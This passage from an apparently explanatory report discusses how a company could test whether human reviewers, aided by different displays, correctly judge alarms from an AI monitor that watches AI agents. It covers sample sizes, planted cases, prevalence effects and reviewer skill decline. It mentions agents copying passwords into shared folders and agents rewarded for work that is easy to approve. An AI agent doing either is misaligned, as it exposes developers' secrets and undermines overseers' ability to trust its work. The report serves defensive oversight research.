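| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although these left them much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. Even with explanations, people would have done about as well by accepting every recommendation, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

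Artificial tasks can also mislead. Another 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation, a common test of explanations. They were equally accurate with both types, and most preferred the similar meals. A designer who relied on this test would have missed the difference in performance and found the opposite preference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, which they could ignore when making their own decisions. Thinking aloud seemed to have a similar effect in a small follow-up study, so reviewers should not have to talk through their decisions during the trial.

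The participants also need to resemble the people who will review the alarms. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise research on oversight for relying on artificial tasks and proxy measures.

The time reviewers take is worth recording, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Agreement with the monitor is also a poor measure of better decisions, because it rises whenever a display becomes more persuasive. People's ratings of their own work have limited use too. In Dissanayake's experiment, people rated their checking as more thorough on defects they caught (4.14 out of 5) than on those they missed (3.49), but a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's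 other ratings, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do.

### What wrong predictions did to nurses

Average accuracy can also hide serious failures. In 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on a simulated remote-monitoring task. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant rated their concern about each of 10 patients from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave higher ratings to patients with emergencies than to patients without them.

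Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, lab results and demographic details. They worked under four conditions:

- no AI help
- a percentage prediction that the patient would soon need emergency care
- AI annotations marking relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations.

The AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

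A fall of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose participants without AI rate emergency patients three points higher on average than other patients. An improvement of 53% to 67% would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A fall of 96% would nearly eliminate the gap, and a fall of 120% would reverse it, meaning participants would worry more about the patients who were not in danger.

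Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference to this problem, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. This is another reason to let reviewers study the evidence before they see the monitor's verdict.

Morey and colleagues argue that organisations must test people and algorithms together. When the algorithm's prediction was misleading, nurses misjudged cases that they found easy on their own. Separate tests would have shown only that the algorithm struggled with some cases nurses found easy, so a designer might have expected the nurses to correct it. Morey and colleagues also argue that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, so a company can't solve the problem just by choosing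 experienced reviewers.

The second requirement in Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) is to test the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. Suppose an AI gives its best predictions in 80% of cases, improving people's performance by 60%, and its worst in the other 20%, reducing it by 108%. The average would be a 26% improvement, even though people could no longer recognise an emergency in one case out of five.

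The experiment is a limited guide to alarm review. With 10 patients, the most extreme results probably depend on a few cases, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. A reviewer of AI agents can also message the developer, which may limit the harm. Still, the company should include many high-band false alarms and low-band true alarms in its trial and report each group separately, because the monitor is most misleading in those cases.

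### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose reviewers confirm 70% of true alarms with the evidence panel, and the company wants to detect a rise to 80% with the explanation. The number of true-alarm judgements it needs for each display is approximately

n = [z(0.975) + z(0.80)]² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.80. The first z value, 1.96, limits to 5% the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The second, 0.84, gives the trial a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Detecting a change of a different size requires a very different sample size.

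| Change to detect | Judgements per display |
|---|---|
| True alarms confirmed: 70% to 90% | 59 |
| True alarms confirmed: 70% to 80% | 290 |
| True alarms confirmed: 70% to 75% | 1,250 |
| False alarms confirmed: 20% to 10% | 200 |

Many published comparisons are far smaller. Grunde-McLaughlin's final study had 24 wrong answers per display, and people caught 54% of them. By the same formula, a trial of that size would reliably detect an improvement only if the share caught rose to about 88%.

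The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but one cautious reviewer may wrongly dismiss many alarms. If each reviewer uses only one display and judges m true alarms, the company should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The company then needs about 570 judgements, or 29 reviewers, for each display.

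Few companies have 58 reviewers, and this one has enough work for only about three full-time. But if each person uses both displays, a cautious reviewer affects both results about equally, and the requirement falls back to roughly 290 judgments of true alarms per display. Six part-time reviewers could each judge 97 true alarms and 97 false ones, half with each display, which would take each reviewer about 39 hours. The company's queue produces 97 true alarms in about six days, but someone would have to investigate every alarm from those days to find them.

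Results from six reviewers may not apply to reviewers the company hires later. They would also be imprecise for small groups of cases. If 12 of the 97 true alarms come from the low band, the trial yields 36 judgements of those alarms per display. It would probably detect a drop from 70% to 39%, but it could easily miss a drop of 10 points.

### Why a realistic mix of cases is impractical

The trial needs 290 judgements of true alarms per display. When true alarms are rarer, reviewers must read a larger number of acceptable cases to reach 290.

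| Mix of cases | Share that are real | Cases per display | Review time per display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched trial | 50% | 580 | 116 hours |
| Current queue | 14% | 2,070 | 414 hours |
| Queue without the second check | 0.9% | 32,500 | 6,500 hours |
| All sessions | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 million | 580,000 hours |

A trial with true cases at their base rate would take one person more than 300 years for each display. Including a higher proportion of true cases makes the trial practical but reduces the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

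Specialists show a similar effect in their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine screening work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 of the added mammograms in a laboratory session.

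| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the laboratory, the radiologists were more willing to flag a mammogram. Their d′ was also higher, which a change in criterion alone would not explain. The mix of cases may not account for the whole difference, because the radiologists also knew they were in a study. Whatever the cause, an enriched trial would probably make the company's reviewers look better at catching misbehaviour than they are in practice.

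Enrichment can also reverse the ranking of two displays. In the company's earlier test, the one-sided explanation lowered overall accuracy by 6.5 points at the real queue's mix of alarms. If half the alarms had been true, and reviewers had judged true and false alarms correctly at the same rates, it would have raised overall accuracy from 80% to 82.5%. The company should recalculate any overall score for the real mix. Those rates may also change with the mix, so it should then check the winning display in the live queue.

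### Checking the display after launch

Planted cases are the most direct check. Evans and colleagues' radiologists did not report recognising any of the planted cases, and the software identified a case as planted only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. The company's software would also have to intercept any action a reviewer takes on a planted alarm, so that the reviewer doesn't pause a real agent or change a real password.

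Airports already test screeners routinely by projecting images of weapons and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' baggage. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who detect too few of these images, and the screeners must pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected images. For the study, 51 of the airport's screeners also rated how realistic 600 of the images looked. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because an object seemed to float or lay where no attacker would hide it. This was true of 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

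If reviewers can recognise planted cases, their detection rate will overstate how well they find real ones. The company should stage misbehaviour within otherwise normal sessions, with a plausible task and developer messages, instead of editing an old record to show a password being copied.

The ten solved cases that the company might add to the queue each day could serve as plants. Five of them would be real misbehaviour, which would provide 150 tests a month. If reviewers caught 70% of these, the margin of error for the whole team would be about 7 percentage points. Each of the six reviewers would get 25 tests, so the margin for an individual score would be about 18 points. A reviewer whose true rate was 70% would score below 60% by chance in about one month out of ten, so a single month's score is a poor reason to retrain anyone.

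Feedback on planted cases may sharpen attention only briefly. In Dissanayake's experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference is tentative. If it holds, the company should spread planted cases through the day and not measure performance on an alarm that comes right after a planted case.

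Planted alarms can't reveal what the monitor misses, so the company also needs to sample unflagged sessions. If reviewers find nothing in n sessions chosen at random, the true rate of missed cases could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Even if they found nothing in 3,000 sessions, the monitor could still be missing almost 200 cases a day. Suppose instead that fixed rules pick out 2,000 unflagged sessions a day with sensitive actions, including the two bad sessions the monitor misses each day. Reviewing a random 20 of the 2,000 would take four hours a day and find a bad session about every seven weeks. The company should also keep a small purely random sample, in case the rules miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

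Having two people review the same alarms can help estimate how many real ones reviewers dismiss. Suppose they work independently, and later investigation shows that each correctly confirmed 70 alarms, including 49 that both confirmed. The second reviewer found 49 of the first reviewer's 70, or 70%. If that rate applies to all real alarms, there are about 100, and both reviewers missed about nine of them. The number they both missed is probably higher, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases.

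The company should also look for gradual decline in the quality of reviews. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, reviewers who disagree with the system less over time, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these could have a harmless cause. For example, reviews may get shorter because reviewers have become more skilled. Planted cases can show whether accuracy has held up. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% takes about 350 planted cases before the change and 350 after, so at 150 a month the company should compare quarters.

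Tracking of this kind is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave an alarm open without examining it, so review times are easier to fake than results from planted cases.

### Can any display rescue human review?

Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly to relying on human review, arguing that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. As an agent does more of the work, people get less practice at it and understand less of what is happening. They approve routine requests with less and less thought, and are least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Their approvals may then become training data, which rewards agents for work that is easy to approve. The same could happen to the company's monitor if it learned from careless dismissals.

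On this view, a better display can't solve the problem alone, because reviewers need the same weakening abilities to use it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but also call for breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and rewards for careful review. They point out that some safeguards, such as rotation and planted cases, keep working even when a reviewer's judgement has declined.

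Their case for long-term decline is plausible, but they don't cite a study that followed alarm reviewers for months. Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They also focus on people who supervise an agent they are using for their own work. A dedicated reviewer has less to gain from approving the agent's work, but probably also has less practice doing that kind of work.

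Evidence from other fields suggests that people can spend years looking for rare targets without losing the ability to find them. The airport screeners who rated the planted images had worked for almost nine years on average, and their airport's detection rate was 88%, though unrealistic images may have inflated it. The radiologists in Evans's study, who had 5 to 30 years of experience, missed many cancers in routine work but found most of the same ones in the laboratory, so they still had the skill. Both groups searched images themselves, however, and supervising AI agents may be worse for people's skills.

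The company can test the objection by adding an ideal display to its trial. Investigators who know the answer to each case would select the decisive evidence by hand and remove every error. No monitor could match this display, so if reviewers still did badly with it, a realistic one would be unlikely to help. The trial should include both new reviewers and reviewers with months of experience, and should retest some of the experienced ones after a break from the job.

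| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Reviewers do well with the ideal display but badly with the real one | The display |
| New reviewers do well, but long-serving ones do badly with every display and recover after a break | Workload and working conditions |
| Long-serving reviewers do badly with every display, and neither breaks nor retraining help | Lasting loss of skill, as the objection predicts |
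| Even new, rested reviewers do badly with the ideal display and plenty of time | The task is unsuitable for human review |

"Badly" here means no better than the monitor alone. Under the best automatic rule, the monitor's errors do as much harm to the company as 54 false confirmations a day. The trial must also be large enough to rule out a useful improvement. With 290 true-alarm judgements per display, the real gain could still be about 7 points even if the measured difference were zero.

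Either of the last two results would be a strong reason to stop relying on reviewers for that type of alarm. For password copies, the company could block agents from writing secrets to shared folders unless the developer approves the copy first.
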